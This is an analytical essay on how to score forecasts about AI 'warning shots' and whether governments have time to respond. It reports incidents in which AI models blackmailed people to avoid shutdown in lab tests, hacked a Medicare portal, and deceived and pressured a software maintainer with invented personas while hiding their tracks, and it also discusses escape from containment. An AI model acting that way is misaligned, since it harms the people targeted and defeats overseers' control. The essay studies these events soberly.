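Because nothing bad happens in a near miss, people can read it as evidence of danger or of safety. Some see the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as proof of how dangerous it was, and others as proof that it was never going to end in nuclear war. After a real accident, investigators find many earlier warnings. Gwern says this is because people had reasons to ignore those warnings at the time, but hindsight bias must also make some of them look clearer than they were.

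The charge of circularity works well against a skeptic who refuses to say in advance what would count as a warning shot, but less well against a forecaster. Kokotajlo was predicting other people's opinions, which a pollster can measure. A clairvoyant could also settle his original version without asking what "warning shot" means, provided that Kokotajlo had first listed the relevant people. But Gwern is right that two people can know every detail of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a warning shot.

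The remedy is to replace the question of whether something was a warning shot with two others, one about the event and one about the reaction. The first is what the AI did, to whom, and how much damage followed. The second is how many people in a named group changed their minds, or what a named institution did. Each question gets its own resolution criteria, probability and score. Someone who correctly predicted the incidents but wrongly expected them to cause alarm then gets credit on the first question and a penalty on the second.

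### Shah's scale of severity

Kokotajlo suggested that everyone "just get quantitative" and assign probabilities to warning shots of increasing severity. Shah did so in the discussion under Hubinger's 2020 post. His are among the few probabilities anyone gave for warning shots before 2023.

| Severity | Shah's probability | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, and people say "well of course that happened" | Has already happened | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it seems to grasp it; GPT-3 gives serious answers to nonsense questions that it can recognize as nonsense |
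| Minor, with some actual damage, mostly to reputation or trust | 95% | An assistant claims it can't use a scheduling tool because it prefers email; a cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug |
| Moderate, comparable to things the law punishes | 90% | An AI running a company embezzles money; an AI runs a Ponzi scheme its designers wouldn't endorse; an AI helps minors find shops selling drugs and alcohol |
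| Major, with lots of damage, and huge news | 60% | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone; an AI tortures a rival company's employees for its secrets |
| "Strong": an AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% | None; attempts that only other AIs defeat do not count |

Shah found some of his own examples implausible, and explained the 20% mostly as "idk, seems unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

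These probabilities are conditional. Shah assumed that "we have not yet solved the problem in practice" by the time AIs do a substantial amount of work and can "deliberately" cause damage of the level in question. He made this assumption because he thought people might solve the problem before any warning came, or that there might never have been a problem, and he did not want such cases to lower his numbers. He also assumed that there would be no discontinuity. Whether these conditions hold is a separate question from whether the events have occurred.

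Each rung requires a different capability. An AI that can embezzle money may exist years before one that can blow up a building. The 90% and 60% figures therefore describe different moments, so a scorer can't subtract one from the other and conclude that Shah gave a 30% chance to moderate crimes being the worst that happens.

Copies of this discussion sometimes omit the commenters' names. Kokotajlo and Shah use "warning shot" in different senses within a few lines of each other, so a scorer should check each comment's author and date on the original forum before attributing it to anyone.

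### Definitions with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute later wrote much more precise definitions. Two came from interviews conducted for *Conditional Trees* between May 2022 and October 2023, so they are useful standards for comparison but not evidence of what anyone meant in 2020.

The first is a warning shot of *administrative disempowerment*. It happens if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

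- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population, or worth at least 0.5% of economic output, for over a year;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer;
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or longer;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year or longer.

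In Australia, which has about 27 million people, the first item would mean frozen assets for about 270,000 people. A judge could apply these thresholds without knowing anything about AI safety. But the summary of the question does not require the AI to disobey anyone. A government that used AI to run its censorship could meet the fourth item with a system that worked as intended, and few of the people arguing in 2020 would have counted that as the kind of warning they meant.

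The second is a warning shot of *power-seeking behavior*, with a deadline of 2050. To count, an AI must do something like acquire significant resources, control financial accounts, manipulate people, infiltrate key systems, seize weapons, spread copies of itself or hack, forcing its developers to try to disable or destroy it. The summary includes the condition "costing >$5M", which could refer to the AI or to the attempt to stop it. Most leading models easily cost more than that, but switching one off might cost very little, so a scorer has to decide which meaning applies before judging any case.

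*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. The project provides a third definition, in which "escalating warning shots" involve AI killing large numbers of people or causing large amounts of damage. This resembles Shah's "major" rung, with no requirement that anybody be persuaded.

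### Four cases

**Bing's "Sydney".** In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill some users or report them to the police, though it could do neither. According to Gwern, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin treated this as a bug to patch, while people on the internet joked about Sydney's remarks and set them to music. The public was using the chatbot, so it was certainly deployed. The clearest damage was to Microsoft's reputation.

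**Blackmail experiments.** In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models working for fictional companies learned that someone planned to shut them down or replace them, and found compromising information about that person. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the person 96% of the time, and models from other developers also did so. Nobody was harmed, because the victims were fictional.

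Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss such findings in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that around 2010 some people argued the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025 AIs had done both in tests, and the response, they write, was "a collective shrug". They think this was partly because each sign came in the least worrying form possible, with the AIs misbehaving only some of the time, in contrived settings, and perhaps as role-play.

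On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model got into Australian government systems, including a website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's explanation that the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The government said the model reached both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

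OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity. It informed the government on September 10, 84 days after the event. It says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in a total of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

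In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment. In August, AISI had found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

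### How the cases score

The verdicts below follow the ordinary meaning of each definition. "Depends" marks the places where fair judges could disagree.

| Definition | Sydney, 2023 | Laboratory blackmail, 2025 | Medicare, 2026 | Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: one event changes the minds of over half of skeptics | No | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Kokotajlo, relaxed: a series of events changes the minds of 10% | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
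| Kokotajlo, by damage: a death or millions of dollars lost | No | No | No sign of it | No |
| Hubinger: a deployed model does obvious real-world harm | Depends | No | Depends | No |
| Hubinger's forecast: such harm from deceptive alignment | No | No | No | No |
| Shah: evidence that could create expert consensus | Yes, minor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwern: a danger shows itself and nothing bad happens | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
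| Shah's scale: minor damage (95%) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shah's scale: comparable to a crime (90%) | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Shah's scale: major damage (60%) | No | No | No | No |
| Shah's scale: failed takeover (20%) | No | No | No | No |
| Administrative disempowerment | No | No | No | No |
| Power-seeking behavior | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Escalating warning shots | No | No | No | No |

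All four cases are warning shots in Shah's sense, and none has been shown to be one in Kokotajlo's original sense. Shah's definition is lenient. He counted the boat race, which is weaker evidence than any of these cases, and almost any surprising result "could" persuade experts. A scorer who wants a real test should ask whether the result actually persuaded them.

Events have reached the 95% and 90% levels of the severity scale. Sydney is enough for the 95% level, since Shah required little more than a loss of trust. For the 90% level, breaking into a government server and trying to plant malicious code under false names are both comparable to crimes. The Mythos 5 attack failed, but the law punishes attempts too. Sydney's death threats qualify only if a threat counts when the speaker can't carry it out, and the laboratory blackmail qualifies only if a crime against an invented person counts.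 Shah did not automatically exclude laboratory evidence, but he described this part of his scale in terms of damage, and the blackmail caused none.

Shah's 60% and 20% predictions are still unresolved. None of the four cases caused damage on the scale of a destroyed building, and none was an attempt to take over the world. Shah set no calendar deadline, so this doesn't make either prediction wrong.

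### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

A strict judge might reject the Mythos 5 case on the 90% rung because Shah wrote of AIs that "deliberately" cause damage. During the attack, the model called its targets "personas" and often described them as simulated parts of the exercise. If it mistook real targets for simulated ones, the incident looks more like a dangerous misunderstanding than a crime.

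*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this for AISI. During the long task, the model relied on a summary of earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

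The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though it was smaller in several of them.

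These experiments make an innocent misunderstanding much less plausible. They don't establish that the model fully recognized that the maintainer was real during the attack, because it gave correct answers only when someone asked it separately. The Medicare breach supports the 90% rung without this complication, unless the judge also insists on knowing what that model thought the server was.

### What counts as deployed, and as deception

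Under Hubinger's definition, an AI is either in a laboratory or in use, but the two 2026 cases fall between these. OpenAI's model was still in research and AISI was running a test, yet both systems reached real computers whose owners had not agreed to this. Both systems count as deployed if "deployed" means "able to affect the outside world", but not if it means "on sale". A judge who chooses the broader meaning must then decide whether there was harm. AISI found none in the Mythos 5 case, which settles it. The Medicare case depends on whether reading non-public government files is itself an obvious harm.

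Hubinger's actual forecast is easier to judge. He predicted no warning shot for deceptive alignment, and none of these cases is one. Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer to finish a task AISI had set, but nothing suggests that it had behaved well in training to conceal some other goal. Anthropic investigated similar incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Anthropic described the recurring problems as biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

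Hubinger's forecast and Shah's 95% and 90% have all survived so far, though readers at the time could easily have thought that one of the two men had to be wrong. Hubinger's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would see the same result whether deceptive AIs were waiting for the right moment or no AI was deceptive.

Whether the two 2026 cases meet the power-seeking definition depends on what the developers did afterwards. Both cases involved hacking, and Mythos 5 also tried to manipulate people. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models, but it did not develop them. If ending a run counts as disabling an AI, and an evaluator's response counts as well as a developer's, Mythos 5 may already satisfy the definition. If the developer has to shut down the model permanently, neither case does. The deadline is 2050,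 so a later case could still satisfy it.

### Other candidates

Four cases are a small selection, and other choices could change the result. Anthropic points to another case, in which someone released an agent known as MJ Rathbun on the open internet. The agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Here a deployed system tried to coerce a real person, so the case fits Hubinger's general definition better than any of the other four, if damage to one man's reputation is an obvious harm. A judge would also need to know whether the agent's owner had asked for the attack. This case wouldn't affect Hubinger's forecast, because the agent didn't hide its aims.

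DW reported another incident in July 2026. OpenAI said its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models. This is better evidence about whether containment works than the Mythos 5 case, because AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access and it did not have to escape to reach its targets.

These incidents matter most for Kokotajlo's relaxed definition, which lets minor events add up. A scorer should ask once whether the whole series moved a tenth of the skeptics, rather than asking this of each incident.

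### Scoring the reactions

Reactions to Sydney and the laboratory blackmail were mild, but the 2026 incidents caused more concern. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The Record wrote that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability and containment. AISI said its own incident was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

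None of this shows that Kokotajlo's test has been passed. He asked whether skeptics had become worried about existential risk, and a prime minister can be furious about a hacked server and a late email without worrying about human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this problem to persist because a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, so people may draw lessons from it that have little to do with superintelligence.

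A survey could settle the matter if it asked the same people before and after. Suppose a pollster had found 200 AI researchers who dismissed existential risk in May 2026, and 30 of them had changed their minds by December. That is 15%, enough for Kokotajlo's relaxed version but far short of the original. The scorer would also need to know how fast opinions were already changing. If 8% of such skeptics had changed their minds in every earlier period of the same length, only 7 percentage points could be attributed to the incidents, and the prediction would fail even the relaxed test. AI also became more capable during those months, which could have worried researchers even without any incidents. The survey should therefore ask people who changed their minds what persuaded them before it names any incident.

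## Testing "governments will have time to respond"

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote that slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, offer "excellent opportunities for human political processes to adapt and respond". He thought that in a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, people would have no time to build new political systems or new computer security and would have to apply the systems they already had.

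Bostrom's optimism therefore doesn't cover the few-year takeoffs that some people later called slow. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* illustrates the difference with invented dates. In its moderate takeoff, computers match an average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and far surpass him by 2060. Someone who waits for human-level AI before reacting has six years. In its slow takeoff, the same person has fifty years before computers even match Einstein.

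Other writers gave no years. Scott Alexander wrote in 2022 that a slow takeoff would make the coming upheaval obvious before the situation became desperate, leaving time to prepare. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* predicts massive economic and technological changes, and probably social ones, before AI becomes superhuman. Such changes would get governments' attention but would also give them many other problems to deal with.

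Several doubters questioned whether governments would respond well, which is a separate issue because a government can respond badly even with plenty of time. The 2020 essay on the pandemic complained that Western governments had a month's notice and wasted it. Daniel Kokotajlo predicted political gridlock, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected regulators to keep useful AI out of the economy.

### Having time, using it and using it well

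The slogan can express three claims:

- **Governments will have time.** A willing government could put a useful measure into force before it was too late.
- **Governments will use the time.** At least one government does so.
- **Governments will use it well.** The measure makes the danger substantially smaller.

Each claim includes the one before it, so its probability can't be higher. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that governments will have time, a 50% chance that they will use it if they have it, and a 40% chance that they will use it well if they use it at all. The chance of a good response is then

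0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

This forecaster can sincerely say that governments will probably have time to respond and that they will probably fail. Bostrom wrote about opportunities, which supports only the claim about having time.

### A measurement with three dates

Call the day on which someone publicly shows a danger S, the day on which a binding measure takes force F, and the last day on which that measure would still be useful L. If

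S < F ≤ L,

a government acted in time, so it must have had time. The reverse doesn't follow. If F comes after L, or no measure ever takes force, governments may have had too little time or may have wasted what they had.

To separate these cases, the scorer needs an estimate of how long a willing government takes to put such a measure into force. Call this n. Governments had time if

L − S ≥ n.

Laws that governments have already passed give a rough value for n, but this value tends to be too high because legislators often choose to delay a law's start so that companies can prepare.

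The hard part is determining L. It is close to what Kokotajlo called the point of no return, which people may recognize only after passing it, if at all. L also differs between policies. A rule about releasing a model is too late once anyone can download an equally capable one, but a rule requiring hospitals to repair their software may still help years later. Better defenses could make L later, and a danger that never leads to catastrophe may have no L.

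The scorer can still set a lower bound on the time available. If the measure would still be useful on day T, L must be later than T, so the time available is longer than T − S. If T − S is at least n, governments had time. Otherwise the claim stays open, and it fails only if L passes before n has elapsed since S. A fair scorer decides what "too late" means for each measure before checking when the measure took force, because otherwise either side can move L to suit itself.

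### How long legislation has taken

| Law | Proposed | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | 39 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for standalone high-risk systems | April 21, 2021 | December 2, 2027 (was August 2, 2026) | 79 months (was 63) |
| California, SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 22 months |
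| Illinois, SB 315 | May 11, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 8 months |
| Illinois, SB 315, safety frameworks and audits | May 11, 2026 | January 1, 2028 | 20 months |

The EU's law came first and took longest. It has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains. An amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start. It delayed those rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse, starting on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

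The postponement matters less to the takeoff debate than it seems to, because the high-risk rules mostly concern ordinary uses of AI. The EU's AI Office still gained its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. From that date, the European Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse. These powers took effect 63 months after the original proposal, which had no chapter on such models until legislators added one during the negotiations.

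The American laws show how much the lag depends on which document counts as the proposal. When *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) was introduced in January 2025, it only declared an intention to legislate. It then became mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers, and only later a broader safety bill (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). But California had started earlier with SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 and vetoed by Newsom that year. Counting from that introduction, the state took almost 23 months.

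The lag in Illinois depends on the starting date. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) began as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment about AI on May 11, 2026, and that both houses had passed the bill by May 29, 18 days later. Edly-Allen had already filed a separate bill, Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), on February 3, and could borrow from existing laws in California and New York. The lag to January 2027 is 8 months from the amendment, 11 from the February bill and 23 from the loan bill. The amendment is the best starting point for measuring how fast a legislature can move with a model to copy, but California's two attempts are a better guide for a legislature starting from nothing.

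Much of each lag came after the vote. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Whistleblower protections start about six months after that, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives large developers until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's database entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). That version would have taken effect after 90 days. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect in January 2027. Legislators who felt more urgency could have cut months from these lags without drafting the laws any faster.

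### An order that took effect at once

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored 19 days later, on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. An executive order in June had set up only a voluntary framework, giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

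The value of n is close to zero for an order like this, because the law behind it already exists. Bostrom expected this kind of response in a moderate takeoff, with governments applying existing tools to a new problem. The order is also easy to undo. It shows that a government could remove a model from the market within a day, but not that it could keep a dangerous one off the market for a year, or that it had chosen the right models.

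Congress has not passed a lasting replacement. As of December 4, 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Most measures in another, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it were signed on January 1, 2027, they would not start until July 2028.

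### AI hacking from April to December 2026

Hacking is a good test case because the UK's AI Security Institute has repeatedly measured models' ability to do it and published the results. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

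OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenses. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

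Later models could do much more. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

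On December 1, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports tests on its hardest simulated network. Both models broke in without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

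The scorer now has to choose S. If the danger is that AI can take over a weakly defended network by itself, AISI showed it in April, and between 219 and 248 days of the available time had passed by December 5, depending on the day in April. If the network must be hardened, AISI showed it on December 1, and only four days had passed by December 5.

Governments can issue an emergency order almost immediately, so they had time for one unless April was already too late. The new Illinois law took effect 235 days after it was amended, which is about as long as the whole period so far. Governments had time for a law as slow as SB 53 only if the measure would still be useful in April 2027. For a law as slow as the RAISE Act, the date is February 2028, and for one as slow as the EU AI Act, it is July 2029.

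One way to set L is to treat a law on releases as too late for a given ability once people can freely download a model that has it. In the AI Security Institute's internal tests in 2025, these *open-weight* models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, though the institute later measured narrower gaps. Counting 6 to 10 months from April 2026 puts L between October 2026 and February 2027. An emergency order would arrive in time, a law as quick as Illinois's might, and a law that took 12 months would not.

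This estimate could easily be wrong. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those jumps are hard to copy, L is later. A law that comes too late for the abilities of April 2026 might still be in time for those of 2027.

The danger also grows while legislators work. AISI estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, down from the 8 months it had estimated in November 2025, and newer models have beaten the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every d months, a law that takes m months arrives when it has grown by a factor of

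2^(m/d).

With d = 4.7, the factor is about 6 over the 12 months that SB 53 took and about 26 over the RAISE Act's 22 months. With d = 8, the factors are about 3 and 7. The ability may therefore be very different by the time a law written for its first demonstration takes effect. These figures assume that the trend continues, and task length is not a direct measure of harm.

### What counts as a response

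The table applies three standards to measures in force on December 5, 2026.

| Government | Any rule, even a voluntary one | A binding rule | A rule that could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York | From 2027 | From 2027 | No |
| Illinois | From 2027 | From 2027 | No |
| US federal government | Yes | Export controls, used for 19 days | Export controls, used for 19 days |

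By the two looser standards, California had responded before AISI's April demonstration. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including some autonomous cyberattacks that could injure or kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. F came before S here, so the state needed none of the time the demonstration left.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), nonetheless calls the bill "very light-touch". The bill requires developers to follow whatever framework they publish, but sets no standards for what they must do about a risk. A company that released a model after promising in its framework to withhold it could face a fine of up to $1 million, but the state couldn't stop the release. To meet objections, legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and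 cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

New York dropped a stronger rule. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The replacement, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. Developers must file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but it covers matters such as owners and contact details. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

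Ninety days from December 19, 2025, is March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement, so a literal-minded judge could argue that New York banned dangerous releases for about a week. Resolution criteria could avoid that argument by requiring a rule to stay in force for, say, six months, which would also exclude the Commerce Department's order.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul as objecting that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair at least for the ban, because although the bill put numbers on critical harm, "unreasonable risk" would fail the clairvoyance test. People who think an unclear ban is worse than clear reporting duties can see the change as a good use of the time, while those who wanted a way to stop dangerous models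 will see it as a bad one. The dates can't settle that dispute, and neither view shows that New York ran out of time.

### What each side can fairly claim

An optimist can claim that governments had time for some binding responses. California's law was in force before AISI's April demonstration, and within about four months of the demonstration both Washington and Brussels had powers that could take a model off the market. If "governments will have time to respond" means only this, it has come true. The optimist can also argue that legislators chose many of the delays, so a frightened government could probably act faster than these lags suggest.

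We don't yet know whether a government that started in April 2026 could write and pass a new law able to stop a release before it was too late, so the optimist can't yet claim that there is time. No American legislature has such a law in force, and Europe's took more than five years, most of them before the danger was visible.

The margin looks thin. In about eight months, AI went from sometimes beating a weakly defended test network to reliably beating a hardened one. Illinois needed roughly as long to put a mostly borrowed law into force. If the next danger grows as quickly, governments may have time to use only the tools they already have. But the vetoed bill in California, the deleted ban in New York and the unpassed bills in Congress aren't evidence that governments lacked time. In each case politicians had a proposal and rejected it, weakened it or have not yet acted on it.

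## Claims whose time has not run out

Many of the old claims are still open in December 2026. Rohin Shah's 60% estimate for major damage has no calendar deadline, and the Forecasting Research Institute's question about power-seeking AI runs to 2050. Marking open claims wrong penalizes forecasters for predicting events that may still happen, but ignoring the claims throws away evidence.

Most open claims can be settled early in only one direction. If an AI caused a major disaster tomorrow, that would confirm the claim "An AI will cause a major disaster by the end of 2035" and refute the claim that no AI will. If no such disaster happens, nobody can settle either claim before 2036. Without a deadline, the absence of a disaster could never refute the first claim or confirm the second.

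### Why counting only settled claims misleads

Suppose that 100 unrelated events each have a 30% chance of happening between the start of 2021 and the end of 2035, with the risk spread evenly over time. By the end of 2026, about 13 of them have happened, and the other 87 still could. Scored on those 13 alone, a forecaster who gave every event the correct 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, and one who gave every event 90% has a score of 0.01. In 2036, when about 30 events have happened and 70 have not, the first forecaster's score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.57.

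Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. Until every deadline had passed, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. Lehmann also examined 2,018 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after August 2024, when he collected the data, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

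Earthquake forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the forecast had put the chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. That looks like a bad miss only if we ignore all the areas where no large earthquake has happened yet.

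Lehmann's remedy is to count a claim only after its deadline, even if the event happened years earlier. The claim about the Olympiad gold medal counts under this rule because its deadline was the end of 2025. Shah's predictions don't count yet. Events have reached his 95% and 90% levels, but averaging those two without the 60% and 20% levels would make his record look too good. A scorer would first have to give all four levels a common deadline.

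The timing of rewards can also distort the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the series in the second game, but Bob can't win it until the third. If they are equally good, Alice's chance of winning the series is 75%. Now pay a forecaster by the Brier score as soon as the series ends, and suppose the forecaster values money after the second game 50% more than money after the third. The best number to report is

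(q + er) / (1 + er) = (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.80,

where q is the true chance that Alice wins, e is the chance that she wins early, and r is the extra value of early payment. The same forecaster, if asked about Bob, would say 20% instead of 25%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such exaggeration in data from a real forecasting tournament.

Some scoring systems create this incentive even for patient forecasters. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers a question with a 10% chance of settling as "yes" in two weeks and a 90% chance of settling as "no" after a year. If a site averages daily scores over the life of the question, the first two weeks make up the whole score in the "yes" case but only about 1/26 of it in the "no" case. A forecaster then does best by reporting 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/26), or about 74%, during those weeks. A scorer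 who uses such a site's forecasts as the rival view should expect them to lean toward early events.

Public attention affects writers on AI takeoff much as payment by Brier score would, although nobody was paying them that way. A writer who correctly predicts a disaster may become famous on the day it happens, but few people will congratulate a writer in 2036 for correctly predicting that no disaster would occur.

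### How much evidence "nothing yet" provides

Leaving out every open claim avoids the bias but wastes information, since six years without a predicted event should have some effect on the score. Suppose that at the start of 2021 one person gave an event a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2035, a rival gave it 30%, and it has still not happened at the end of 2026.

The calculation uses the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Divide the period into many short steps of length Δ. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance of getting through one step without the event is 1 − h(t)Δ. Multiplying these chances together and letting the steps shrink gives the probability of no event by time t:

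S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start until t. A forecaster who gives probability p to the event by the deadline T is saying that S(T) = 1 − p. Let w be the share of the total hazard that falls before t, so that H(t) = w × H(T). Then

S(t) = e^(−w × H(T)) = (1 − p)^w.

With a constant hazard rate, w is the share of the time that has passed, 6/15 = 0.4. The probability of no event so far is 0.1^0.4 = 0.40 for the person who said 90%, and 0.7^0.4 = 0.87 for the rival. Dividing 0.87 by 0.40 gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 2.2, so the uneventful years were about 2.2 times as probable on the rival's view.

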